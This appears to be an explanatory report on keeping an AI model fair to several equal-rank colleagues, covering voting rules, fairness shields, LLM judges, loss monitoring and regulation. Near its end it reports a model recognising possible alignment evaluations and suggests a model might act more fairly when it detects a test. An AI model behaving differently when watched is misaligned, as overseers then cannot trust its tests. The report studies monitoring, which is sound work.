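1. Write 40 clashes among three simulated colleagues of equal rank. Fix what each of them wants in advance, and give each the weakest case equally often, as nearly as 40 clashes allow.
2. Let the assistant settle all 40 in a row, keeping its messages and notes from one clash to the next.
3. Repeat the series 100 times. Each time, shuffle the order of the clashes and change which name goes with which role, tone and place in the list.
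4. Run everything again with an assistant that remembers nothing.

If an assistant always decided on the merits, nobody would lose more than 14 times. If an assistant drew lots instead, someone would lose 22 or more times in about one series out of 100, and the chance of this happening in five or more of the 100 series would be below 1 percent.

The shuffling would help identify the cause. If the mildest speaker lost most often in every order, the assistant would have a fixed bias against mild speakers. If the biggest loser were usually whoever lost the first few clashes, and this pattern disappeared without memory, then losing once would make the next loss more likely. A further version could have Ana and Ben agree more often, to test whether the assistant simply follows the majority.

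Each version needs 4,000 decisions, fewer than So and Imas ran in their main study. Simulating the colleagues is harder, because simulated users may not become discouraged or stop objecting as people do. Yang et al. also found that success at scheduling depended on which model played the users. A trial with real teams would take months, but it could also let researchers record whether the person who keeps losing eventually stops asking.

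## Decision rules that make up for past losses

If Carla lost every tie because her name comes last in the alphabet, the assistant can fix this by breaking ties at random. But that won't make up for her past losses, and under majority choice someone may keep losing even when the procedure has no flaw to fix. Researchers in sequential social choice have designed rules that give people who lost earlier decisions more influence over the next one.

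### Weights that shrink with each success

In one of these rules, which Lackner proposed, a person who has got their way s times has weight 1/(1 + s). The group adds up the weights of each option's supporters and chooses the option with the highest total. Take the eight friends who have dinner together every week, five of whom always want pizza and three curry:

| Dinner | Pizza (5 people) | Curry (3 people) | Choice |
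|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 3 × 1 = 3 | Pizza |
| 2 | 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 | 3 | Curry |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 | Pizza |
| 4 | 5 × 1/3 = 1.67 | 1.5 | Pizza |
| 5 | 5 × 1/4 = 1.25 | 1.5 | Curry |
| 6 | 1.25 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 | Pizza |
| 7 | 5 × 1/5 = 1 | 1 | Tie, say pizza |
| 8 | 5 × 1/6 = 0.83 | 1 | Curry |

If curry wins the tie at dinner 7, pizza wins dinner 8, so the split is five to three either way.

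The rule's effect on Carla depends on the options. Ana and Ben have each got their way 31 times and Carla 18 times, so their weights are 1/32, 1/32 and 1/19. If the assistant can pick any one of the three to lose, it will satisfy Carla in all of the next 26 clashes while Ana and Ben take turns losing, until each of them has 22 losses. But if every clash has only two options and Ana and Ben want the same one, their combined weight of 2/32 exceeds Carla's 1/19. She then loses the next six clashes, because she has already had more than her proportional share of such decisions.

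The rule can also disadvantage people who are easy to please. Suppose Ana and Ben want different things in 20 decisions and Carla accepts either. Carla gets her way 20 times and the others 10 times each. If Ana and Ben then start to agree against Carla, she loses the next 31 decisions in a row. Lackner and Maly prove that dry spells can be arbitrarily long under any rule whose weights depend only on how often people have won, or only on how often they have lost.

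A rule called Perpetual Reset avoids this. It raises a person's weight by 1 after each loss and resets it to 1 after each success, so in a team of three nobody can lose four times in a row. However, the rule is not proportional, because among the eight friends it alternates between pizza and curry, which gives the three curry lovers their choice at half the dinners.

### Phragmén, Equal Shares and Proportional Approval Voting

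Chandak and colleagues study three rules that come from methods for electing committees. All three guarantee a share of the decisions to any group whose members agree every time. Two of them, Sequential Phragmén and Proportional Approval Voting, also protect groups that agree only some of the time.

*Sequential Phragmén* treats each decision as a burden of 1 that its supporters share. It chooses the option that keeps the highest resulting burden among those who share it as low as possible. If xᵢ is the burden that person i already carries, the score of an option is

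(sum of xᵢ over the people who share the burden + 1) ÷ (number of people who share it),

and the option with the lowest score wins. Supporters who already carry more than this pay nothing. At the first dinner, pizza would put a burden of 1/5 on each supporter and curry 1/3, so pizza wins. The later choices match those in the table.

An easy-going colleague fares better under this rule. When Carla accepts whatever Ana or Ben wants, she shares the burden each time, and after 20 decisions each of the three carries between 6.4 and 6.8. If Ana and Ben then unite against her, Carla repeatedly loses two decisions and wins the third.

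The *Method of Equal Shares* gives each of n people a budget of 1 and charges the winning option's supporters a total of n ÷ T for each of T decisions. It chooses the option that minimizes the largest individual payment. With eight people and eight dinners, the price is 1, so the five pizza supporters would pay 0.2 each and the three curry supporters 0.33 each. Pizza wins the first five dinners, until its supporters have spent everything, and curry wins the last three. Each group's share of wins matches its size, but the curry lovers wait five weeks for their first win.

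Waiting is more harmful when people's wishes change. Suppose three of eight people agree with one another in the first ten of 16 decisions, while the other five agree with one another in all 16. The five win the first ten decisions and run out of money. The three still have their full budgets, but each now wants something different, so each can afford only two decisions. Under EJR, at least one of the three should have won three decisions.

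*Proportional Approval Voting* (PAV) scores all the decisions together. A person who gets their way U times contributes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/U points, and PAV chooses the sequence with the most points. For the eight friends, a five-to-three split of the decisions scores 16.92, compared with 16.75 for six to two and 16.67 for four to four. Finding the best sequence can take impractically long. Chandak and colleagues show that a faster version, which changes one decision at a time as long as each change raises the score by enough, has the same guarantees.

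| Rule | What it must know about the future | Strongest guarantee | What it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 1/(1 + s) | Nothing | Proportional shares when wishes never change | Weak PJR |
| Sequential Phragmén | Nothing | PJR | Weak EJR |
| Equal Shares | The number of decisions | Weak EJR | PJR, EJR |
| PAV | Every option and everyone's wishes | EJR | None of the four standards |

An assistant that settles clashes as they arise could use Sequential Phragmén. PAV suits decisions that a team can plan all at once, such as next quarter's meeting times.

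### What proportional rules cost

Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on the Moral Machine data set, which records people's views on whom a self-driving car should endanger when it can't avoid hurting someone. They trained a separate preference model for each of 197 countries and used the models to vote on 100 decisions. For comparison, they trained one combined model on 100 answers from each country. They ran the experiment 1,000 times.

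When the options were drawn at random, the country models mostly agreed, and every rule except taking turns did about equally well. The options were then restricted to the 500 that the models disagreed about most. The table shows the results when each country approved only its favourite among 100 options.

| | Average share of decisions approved | Share approved by the country at the 25th percentile | Gini coefficient |
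|---|---|---|---|
| Combined model | 83% | 36% | 0.17 |
| Majority choice | 83% | 36% | 0.16 |
| PAV | 76% | 39% | 0.15 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 75% | 38% | 0.15 |
| Equal Shares | 74% | 37% | 0.15 |
| Taking turns | 48% | 21% | 0.18 |

Although every country supplied the same amount of training data, the combined model's decisions were not balanced. It chose the same option as majority choice in 87 percent of rounds.

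The Gini coefficient falls only modestly under the proportional rules, from 0.16 or 0.17 to 0.15, though Chandak and colleagues describe it as much smaller. The average country's approval fell by seven to nine percentage points, while approval for a country at the 25th percentile rose by one to three.

Proportional rules help the voters who lose most but lower the average, and this trade-off is far better when a clear minority keeps losing. In a simulation with 20 voters, about a third of them in a separate group, the voter at the 25th percentile got their way on 1 percent of decisions under majority choice. Sequential Phragmén raised this to 22 percent, while the average fell from 49 to 42 percent. On real ballots from Shasta County in California, PAV raised the 25th percentile from 25 to 34 percent and lowered the average only from 60 to 58 percent. An operator should therefore check how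 concentrated the losses are before adopting a proportional rule.

Averages also don't show what happens in single decisions. If Carla is due a success when the invoicing tool breaks, Ben will do the repair and may need an hour longer. None of these rules accounts for how much is at stake, so Carla's success could come in a trivial clash or in one where Ana loses something that matters a great deal to her. One way to limit the damage is to make up for past losses only when the options are nearly equal on their merits.

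### A rule with a ceiling on losses

In a rule by Kozachinskiy and colleagues, everyone starts with weight 1, and each loss multiplies a person's weight by 1 + ε, where ε is a small positive number. The group chooses the option whose opponents have the least combined weight.

Someone who has lost D times has weight (1 + ε)ᴰ, which can't exceed the weight of the whole group. The rule makes the group's weight grow as slowly as it can, so nobody's D can grow quickly. For N people and T decisions with at most k options each, the largest number of losses is at most a constant times

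the (k + 1)th root of C × k × ln N × Tᵏ,

where C is the conflict number. With two options, this is the cube root of 2 × C × ln N × T². If the number of decisions grows eightfold and C stays the same, the ceiling only quadruples, so the share of decisions that anyone can lose is halved.

Carla's team has too many conflicts to benefit. Its conflict number is 40, so the formula gives a ceiling of 54 losses in 40 clashes, which is no protection. The rule also needs T and C to set ε. If the operator doesn't know C, the assistant can start with a guess of 1 and double it whenever someone's losses exceed the ceiling. The same method works for T.

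For two options, Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that there is a better strategy, whose losses grow roughly like √(C × T). But their only method for finding it is an exhaustive search that takes exponential time.

### Why helping whoever has lost most can fail

A manager who had seen Carla's record might give the assistant the simpler instruction to always satisfy the person with the most losses. This works in Carla's team if the assistant can choose who loses each clash. In a larger group, it can leave someone losing half of all decisions, even if no two people clash more than once.

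Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove this with a construction, which the table below shows for 100 people and 100 decisions. Anyone not listed in the table accepts either option.

| Round | Wants only pizza | Wants only curry | Choice | Most losses so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person 1 | Person 2 | Pizza | Person 2 has 1 |
| 2 | Person 2 | Persons 3 to 100 | Pizza | Persons 2 to 100 have 1 each |
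| 3 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Pizza | Person 4 has 2 |
| 4 | Person 4 | Persons 5 to 100 | Pizza | Persons 4 to 100 have 2 each |

In round 2, person 2 is the only one with a loss, so the rule chooses pizza and 98 people lose. The same thing happens in every even-numbered round, and by the end someone has lost 50 times. If the group had followed the majority in those rounds, nobody would have lost more than twice.

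The rule fails because it depends only on who has the most losses, not on how many people it disappoints to help that person. Exponential weights with a small ε avoid this mistake. In round 2, person 2 has weight 1 + ε and the 98 opponents have a combined weight of 98, so the group chooses curry.

Planning ahead is another way to protect the worst-off person. Lim and colleagues study a group that divides the same set of items repeatedly, with each person getting one item per round, as in a weekly rota. They show that finding the best plan for the worst-off person is computationally hard, even for two rounds. But an efficient method comes within a fixed distance of the best plan however many rounds there are, so the difference matters less as the rota gets longer.

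### The reward for hiding satisfaction

A rule that helps people who lost past decisions gives everyone a reason to look dissatisfied. In *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023) study a simple form of this, in which a person opposes an option they like because it will win anyway.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla vote on a Friday team lunch, which they all want, and then on who gets the one free parking space, which each wants for themselves. Under the 1/(1 + s) rule, if all three vote honestly on the lunch, each has weight 1/2 in the second vote, and an alphabetical tie-break gives Ana the space. If Carla pretends to oppose the lunch, it still takes place, but her weight stays at 1 and she gets the space. Leaving unanimous decisions out of the record wouldn't prevent this, because her false objection makes the lunch vote non-unanimous.

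Lackner and colleagues examine two broad families of rules, which include the 1/(1 + s) rule and PAV. They prove that people can gain by free-riding under every rule in these families except majority choice, which ignores the past. Chandak and colleagues likewise note that no proportional rule can prevent all false votes.

Free-riding can also backfire when a group decides one question at a time. In one example, five people make five decisions under a rule that, where possible, raises the lowest number of successes any person has had. One voter gets their way three times by voting honestly. If they falsely oppose the second decision, the rule helps them in the third, but they then lose the last two and get their way only twice.

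A person can't tell whether a false vote will benefit them without knowing everyone's wishes in later rounds, and even then the calculation is hard. In the researchers' simulations, free-riding helped the voter more often than it hurt them, but the risk of harm was significant. Leximin, a rule that plans the whole sequence of decisions to help the worst-off person first, then the second worst-off and so on, removes that risk.

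### People who miss some decisions

Rules that account for past decisions also require information about what people wanted while they were away. If the assistant assumes that an absent person approves of none of the options, that person returns with too much influence. Suppose Ben goes on leave and misses 12 clashes, which Ana and Carla take turns winning. Under Sequential Phragmén, Ana and Carla then carry a burden of 6 each and Ben carries none. If all three want different things after his return, Ben wins the next six clashes.

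*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each person their own model, which votes for them only when they are absent. This *artificial delegate* learns from past votes how much the person cares about features such as cost or feasibility. It then approves every option that scores above that person's estimated threshold.

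The researchers simulated groups of 20 voters, 14 in a majority and 6 in a minority, who made 50 decisions. Missing votes generally led to longer dry spells. This did the most harm under two rules that adjust people's influence using their past support and successes, and less under Sequential Phragmén. With delegates, fairness stayed fairly stable until voters missed more than half the decisions, which left the delegates too few real votes to learn from.

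The test favoured the delegates because the simulated voters had fixed preferences and weighed features in the same way as the model used to predict their votes. Real people change their minds, and a delegate trained on the votes of someone who has stopped objecting would learn that this person doesn't mind losing. For a short absence, it may be simpler to exclude the decisions a person missed from everyone's totals.

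### Overriding a decision before the limit breaks

An operator may prefer to keep the existing assistant and add a safeguard. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate program that watches each decision and can reverse it. The program ensures that the record is within a fairness limit after a set number of decisions, while keeping the expected disruption from its reversals as low as possible.

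The program works out its policy backwards:

1. It gives every possible final record a cost of zero if it respects the limit and an infinite cost if it doesn't.
2. For each earlier record and each decision that could come next, it compares two costs: that of letting the decision stand, and that of reversing it plus a penalty for the intervention. It keeps the cheaper choice.
3. It averages these costs over the decisions that are likely to come next, and repeats the process back to the start.

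Suppose Carla may lose at most 16 of 40 clashes. A crude safeguard would wait until she had lost 16, around clash 29 at her usual rate, and then decide the last 11 in her favour regardless of the facts. That would reverse about six of the assistant's decisions. A shield that plans ahead would also need to reverse about six, but it could choose clashes in which the assistant had only a slight preference.

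Cano and colleagues tested shields on four data sets about people's income, credit, criminal records and responses to bank marketing. Models with a shield never broke the limit, while those without one broke it in 44 percent of cases under demographic parity and 65 percent under equal opportunity.

With a permitted gap of 10 percentage points between groups, the average loss of accuracy was at most 8.7 points under demographic parity but ranged from 1.6 to 60 points under equal opportunity. A loss of 60 points would make almost any system useless, so an operator should measure the loss on its own data before relying on a shield. Models that developers had already trained to be fair usually lost less accuracy, because they needed fewer corrections.

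If the same shield is restarted every quarter, each quarter can be fair while the half-year is unfair. Shields that took the earlier record into account at the start of each period met the demographic parity limit in every test run. Shields that did not use that record met the limit in 83 or 96 percent of runs, depending on the design.

Abrupt reversals are another drawback. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, replace them with random ones that become more likely as the record gets further from its target. For a target of one third, the shield could reverse one of Carla's losses with probability

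1 − e^(−100 × (her share of losses so far − 1/3)²).

| Carla's share of losses so far | Chance of reversing her next loss |
|---|---|
| 36% | 7% |
| 40% | 36% |
| 55% | 99% |

If the assistant would make Carla lose 55 percent of clashes without the shield, her share would settle at about 39 percent, where the assistant's bias and the shield's corrections balance. A steeper formula would bring it closer to one third. Cano and colleagues prove that a suitable energy shield keeps the running share within a wider range with high probability after an initial period. They also prove that it brings the share into a narrower range in the long run, which the older shields did not guarantee.

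Neither kind of shield removes the cause. If the assistant favours assertive requests, it will keep deciding against Carla, and the shield will keep reversing some of those decisions. The operator should therefore log the original decisions as well as the final ones, because the final decisions alone would make the assistant look fairer than it is.

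## Monitoring an assistant that serves several people

Any rule that compensates for past losses needs an accurate record of who lost. Nobody appears to have built a complete monitor for an assistant with several principals, but researchers have tested many of its parts.

| Step | Tried in practice or in experiments | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Register people and priorities | Reviews that list everyone a system affects | Agreeing on fair shares in advance |
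| 2. Recognise trade-offs | Logs of what an assistant did | Finding trade-offs that nobody mentioned |
| 3. Label who lost | Language models as judges of other outputs | Using them to label losses |
| 4. Store the record | Aggregate studies of conversations | Running totals for each person |
| 5. Test it | Fairness monitors on justice and moderation data | Using them on an assistant's principals |
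| 6. Respond | Automatic reversals, on existing data sets | Notice, appeal and a changed rule |

### Registering people and priorities

The register is a document that the team agrees on before the first clash. For Carla's team, it would fit on one page and list three principals of equal rank, clients as affected outsiders, no standing priorities, a third of the losses for each principal, and a weight for each level of importance. Without a dated register, someone could decide after clash 40 that seniority had always mattered.

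Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tested a broader version of this step in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. Their framework sets out the responsibilities of each stakeholder, from the organisation's leaders to the communities it affects, at each stage of a system's life. They applied it to a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They describe the results as early evidence that the framework is usable and finds real problems.

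Listing Ben's clients in the register doesn't reveal what they want, because they never speak to the assistant. The team can record a substitute measure, such as the number of calls outside each client's office hours, and ask a few clients every quarter whether the times suit them. The team can also give clients a person to complain to. These methods can still miss unhappy clients, since one who hates early calls may switch to another supplier without complaining.

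### Recognising silent trade-offs

Some trade-offs never look like a dispute. For example, the assistant proposes 8:30, everyone accepts, and nobody learns that 10:00 was possible. An assistant can favour someone through the options it leaves out, the person it asks first, or the questions it doesn't ask.

Suppose 12 of the team's 40 clashes were silent in this way, and Carla lost ten of them.

| | Ana's losses | Ben's losses | Carla's losses |
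|---|---|---|---|
| 28 open disputes | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 12 silent trade-offs | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 22 |

A monitor that counted only open disputes would report that Carla lost 12 of 28. If the assistant chose the loser of each dispute at random, there would be about a one-in-five chance of Carla losing 12 or more, so the manager would have no reason to look further.

If the assistant saves the options and everyone's known wishes before it proposes anything, a separate program can flag each proposal that suits some people better than others, whether or not anyone objects. This depends on the assistant listing the options honestly, so a person should compare a few entries with the actual calendars.

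The operator can also randomise the order of options that are equally good. Suppose the assistant offers two times for each of 40 calls. If the team picks the earlier time in 18 of the 20 cases where it is listed first, but in only 8 of the 20 where it is listed second, the order determines the choice in about half of the calls. If the assistant had usually listed the earlier time first, that order put anyone who dislikes early starts at a disadvantage.

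### Labelling who lost

Someone then has to decide who lost each clash. If there are many teams, an operator will probably give this job to a *judge*, a language model that labels text according to written instructions.

The judge should have as little to interpret as possible. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) evaluates spoken dialogue between models. In some of its tasks, the judge only names the option that a pair settled on, and a program compares this with the actual candidates. The judge is never told which models were talking. A loss monitor could likewise have the judge identify what the assistant chose and what each person wanted, with letters in place of names, and have a program compare them.

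Judges do best on narrow questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI models for undesirable behaviour, six people and a judge answered the same yes-or-no questions about model responses. The judge agreed with the people 86.7 percent of the time, nearly as often as the people agreed with one another (88.9 percent).

Judging a whole conversation is much harder. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) collected 200 voice conversations in which a caller booked or changed a flight, usually with an AI agent. People comparing two conversations agreed 84 percent of the time on which agent had handled the task better. Always choosing the shorter conversation gave the right answer 65 percent of the time, and no LLM judge beat that. The judges were fairly small open models, so larger ones may do better. Still, a general question such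 as "Was this fair to Carla?" is a poor question to ask an LLM judge.

High agreement can also be misleading. If Carla lost only 10 percent of a long series of decisions, a judge that always answered "no loss" would be right 90 percent of the time and find nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A judge that agrees with people no more often than chance has a κ of 0, and a perfect one has a κ of 1. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgments. On one popular benchmark, 85 percent agreement corresponded to a κ of only about 0.48. Chance agreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because 85 percent agreement on two equally common answers would give a κ of 0.70. The researchers excluded comparisons that people had called a tie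 from the agreement figure, but apparently included them in κ. Ties matter for a loss record too, because a judge that can't tell when nobody minded a trade-off will record losses that didn't happen.

A judge can be consistent and still biased. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, yet clearly favoured an answer because of its position. To detect this bias, an operator would have to reverse the order of the answers rather than repeat the question. Performance on one task was also a poor predictor of performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on one benchmark and twentieth on a second, so an operator should test a judge on its own teams' messages.

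The labels also depend on which judge assigns them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with itself 86 percent of the time on repeated trials, while different judges agreed only 76 percent of the time. An operator who changes judges should therefore relabel the old entries with the new judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges tend to shift their criteria from one comparison to the next, and that a fixed written rubric substantially reduces this. A team should therefore write one definition of a loss and use it for everyone.

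### Correcting the judge with a human-labelled sample

If people label a sample of the same decisions, the operator can estimate the judge's error rates and correct the totals. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Sensitivity* is the share of real losses that the judge finds, and *specificity* is the share of decisions without a loss that it labels correctly. Then

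true share of losses = (share the judge reports + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge finds 95 percent of Ana's and Ben's losses but only 75 percent of Carla's, because she words her objections mildly. Its specificity is 95 percent for all three.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual losses | 9 | 9 | 22 |
| Losses the judge reports | 10 | 10 | 17 |
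| Corrected with average error rates | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| Corrected with each person's own error rates | 9 | 9 | 21 |

For Carla, the last row comes from (17/40 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.75 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.54, or about 21 losses in 40. Using average error rates recovers less than half of what the judge missed.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) describes a judge that was much better at marking one AI model's biology answers than another's. Applying a shared correction to both models produced a confident but wrong estimate of which model was better at biology. Fiedler studied models rather than people, but the same arithmetic applies to stakeholders who express themselves differently. An operator should therefore check the judge's error rates separately for at least mild and assertive speakers.

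Collecting the human labels takes a lot of work. In one example by Lee and colleagues, a judge with 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity needed about 200 labels to get an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. That is five times the number of clashes in Carla's record, so her team would do better to skip the judge. The assistant could instead ask all three colleagues after each clash whether they can accept the outcome. The judge becomes worthwhile for an operator with a hundred teams.

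The formula also corrects only totals, so it can't identify which of Carla's losses the judge missed. The betting test needs that information because it updates the stake after every clash. If the judge reported only 17 of her 22 losses, Carla's stake after 40 clashes would be 1.3 instead of 42, and almost all the evidence would be lost.

### Storing the record across sessions

The record should have one row for each clash, listing the date, the options, each person's wishes, the outcome, the loser, the weight, any priority that applied, and the versions of the assistant and the judge. Each person should have a single identifier everywhere. If Carla split her use of the assistant evenly between Slack and email, and the log treated her as two people, each would have 11 losses in 20 clashes and a stake of only 6.5.

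Such a record is sensitive. Carla's wishes could reveal when she collects a child or sees a doctor, and a manager could take her total as proof that she is difficult. Removing names does little to protect anyone in a team of three, because everyone remembers who covered the support inbox in the holiday week. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of how requests develop during conversations, warns that conversation logs in general are hard to anonymise. It recommends controlling access and keeping as little data as possible.

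Large studies show that researchers can learn from people's conversations with AI without publishing anyone's messages. *Clio* (2024) describes a privacy-preserving analysis of millions of data points from a major AI assistant. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses ChatGPT or Gemini histories that people were paid to share. The researchers received the conversations without direct identifiers and reported only aggregate results.

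These studies are good evidence that aggregate monitoring is feasible, but an aggregate can't reveal one person who keeps losing. As a compromise, each team's system could calculate individual totals and send the operator only the largest stake, without a name. The operator could then see that some teams have a problem without reading anyone's wishes. Once the time for appeals had passed, the team could delete the messages and keep only the rows.

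### Testing the record

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) built a tool, described in *FairMon*, that could handle part of the testing. It reads decisions as they arrive, calculates and plots fairness figures, and issues a warning when one crosses a limit. The user writes the limits in a specification language called RTLola, where a limit on the difference between two groups' approval rates takes one line.

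For Carla, a trigger could compare her share of losses with a limit of 45 percent. To avoid reacting to a few early losses, FairMon can pull a rate towards an expected value. If that value is one third and has the weight of 20 imaginary clashes, the standard calculation is

(Carla's losses + 20 × 1/3) ÷ (number of clashes + 20).

After four losses in four clashes, this gives 44 percent, just below the limit. After 22 losses in 40, it gives 48 percent, so the monitor issues a warning.

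The researchers tried FairMon on COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. They wrote a fairness rule in 13 lines that had taken 30 in their earlier work. They also connected FairMon to a public EU database in which large online platforms must explain their moderation decisions. In December 2025, the Google Play Store consistently moderated more than 90 percent of reported Italian and English content automatically. For German, the rate often fell below 80 percent but came close to 100 percent at weekends, a pattern that a single monthly average would have hidden.

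FairMon's examples compare groups, but RTLola can also keep a separate calculation for each person. A more serious limitation is that checking a rate against a fixed threshold after every decision doesn't control false alarms. RTLola can calculate new values from old ones, so an operator could have it track each colleague's betting stake and apply the threshold to that instead.

An office would do better with two limits, a stake of 20 to prompt a review of the log and a stake of 60 for a formal finding. If the assistant draws lots, the chance that any of the three colleagues ever reaches 20 is at most 15 percent, which is acceptable if the only consequence is a review. The limit of 60 has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Carla's stake of 42 is high enough for a review but not yet for a formal finding.

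### Responding to an alarm

The reviewer should be someone other than Ana or Ben. The reviewer first checks the labels, since a few wrong labels can trigger or suppress an alarm, and then looks for a cause by comparing similar clashes and replaying some with the names swapped. If the reviewer finds that alphabetical tie-breaking caused 13 of Carla's losses, the manager doesn't have to wait for the stake to reach 60, because the cause is visible in the code.

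Carla should get a notice even if she never complained. It can include her 22 losses in 40 clashes, the 13 or 14 expected under an even split, and the reviewer's findings. It should probably go out after the review, because up to 15 percent of teams with an even-handed assistant will eventually set off the lower alarm. Before the notice goes out, the reviewer should ask all three colleagues to check their own rows, since only they know about losses that the record missed.

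An appeal should go to a person who can change the outcome. Carla might correct a label, ask for a replay of a decision, or object to the next holiday rota while there is still time to change it. People who keep losing may have stopped speaking up, so an appeal that Carla has to start can't replace the automatic review.

The last part of the response is a new rule, such as drawing lots for ties and favouring Carla in close cases until the gap has narrowed. Ana and Ben should know about the rule beforehand, because they are principals too and would otherwise start losing without knowing why. The manager can start a new stake when the rule takes effect. If random tie-breaking has removed the bias and nothing else favours Carla, she should lose about 13 of the next 40 clashes.

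### Who should hold the record

Each possible holder has something the others lack.

| Holder | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can see the same fault in many customers' teams | Doesn't know what each team agreed, and may lose sales if it reports a fault |
| Employer | Knows the roles, agreements and consequences | May benefit if the assistant favours managers |
| Outside auditor | Has less reason to hide a problem | Can see only what the others provide |

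Kim and colleagues' work on assurance describes the same trade-off between an insider's conflict of interest and an outsider's lack of data. FairMon's test on moderation decisions shows that a law can give outsiders access to data, since the researchers could use the EU database without Google's permission. But a public database of office disputes would expose the people it was meant to protect, so an auditor of Carla's assistant would need private access.

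Dividing the job probably works best. The employer keeps the named record, the developer supplies complete logs and receives team-level alarms, and an auditor can inspect both. Carla can read her own rows at any time. In a larger workplace, an elected staff representative could hold the record instead of management.

### Why staged tests can't replace the record

Testing the assistant on invented clashes avoids collecting anyone's data, but a model that recognises a test may behave more fairly in it than in real use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't prove the model would treat Carla differently outside a test, but it makes a good test result weaker evidence that it treats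 her fairly in real use.

Invented clashes also lack the months of messages and habits that may cause the problem. A deployment record includes them but can't show what would have happened if Carla and Ben had swapped places, so the operator needs both and should compare them. If the assistant gives Carla the Friday repair 90 percent of the time in practice but 40 percent of the time when an auditor replays the same cases, the copy may lack part of her history, or the model may have detected the test.

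### What the developers' documents provide

Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec both specify whose instructions count. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the constitution names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes a chain of command that runs from OpenAI through developers to users, and notes that some people may disagree with the result in a particular case.

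OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026 and organised it around five values, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that one of these values, care, includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. That could cover Ben's clients. A new subsection explains how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

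Carla, Ana and Ben all have the same rank, so neither order of authority limits how often Carla can lose. Care and memory might lead a model to notice her losses, but neither is the same as counting them.

### The fiduciary argument

A *fiduciary*, such as a trustee or a lawyer, must act in another person's interest because that person depends on their judgment. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, writes that conversational AI currently has no such duty to its users, and argues that companies should design it as though it did. A fiduciary assistant would have to disclose conflicts of interest, for example at the top of a message. An assistant serving several people could add a similar note when a decision goes against the same person for the fourth time in a row.

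Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the most direct argument for keeping a cumulative record. It runs as follows:

1. Developers control how an assistant behaves, and invite users to rely on it over months.
2. Some harms build up so slowly that a user who reads one exchange at a time can't see them.
3. The developer can see them in the combined data.
4. A fiduciary's duty of care includes finding out what competent judgment requires.
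5. A developer who could detect such a pattern and doesn't look has therefore failed in that duty, even if looking would not have prevented the harm.

Lange asks for monitoring across all users, thresholds that respond to gradual drift, a written plan for responding to alarms, and independent review. The reviewers should have no commercial tie to the developer and be free to publish their findings. Lange also acknowledges that a duty to know gives the developer more power over users, because the developer has to observe them more closely. A developer may limit monitoring to protect privacy, but may not use privacy as an excuse for a design chosen to keep itself ignorant.

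The argument depends on treating developers as fiduciaries, which is contested. It also doesn't cover Carla's case, because Lange leaves conflicts between users to later work and doesn't settle what happens when people use an assistant because their employer requires it. A duty of loyalty to one user is fairly clear, but loyalty to Ana, Ben and Carla at once needs something like a trustee's duty of impartiality.

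### The EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to check that the systems still comply with the Act. High-risk systems include those that employers use to assign tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. That could well cover an assistant that keeps giving Carla repairs because she is fast.

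These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Article 72 does not mention losses that accumulate on one person. A provider could include them in its monitoring plan, but it could also track only accuracy and differences between groups, which would miss Carla's losses. The Act will also require employers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An employer that deletes the logs as soon as the law allows should save each person's running total first, because a pattern like Carla's can take longer than six months to become clear.
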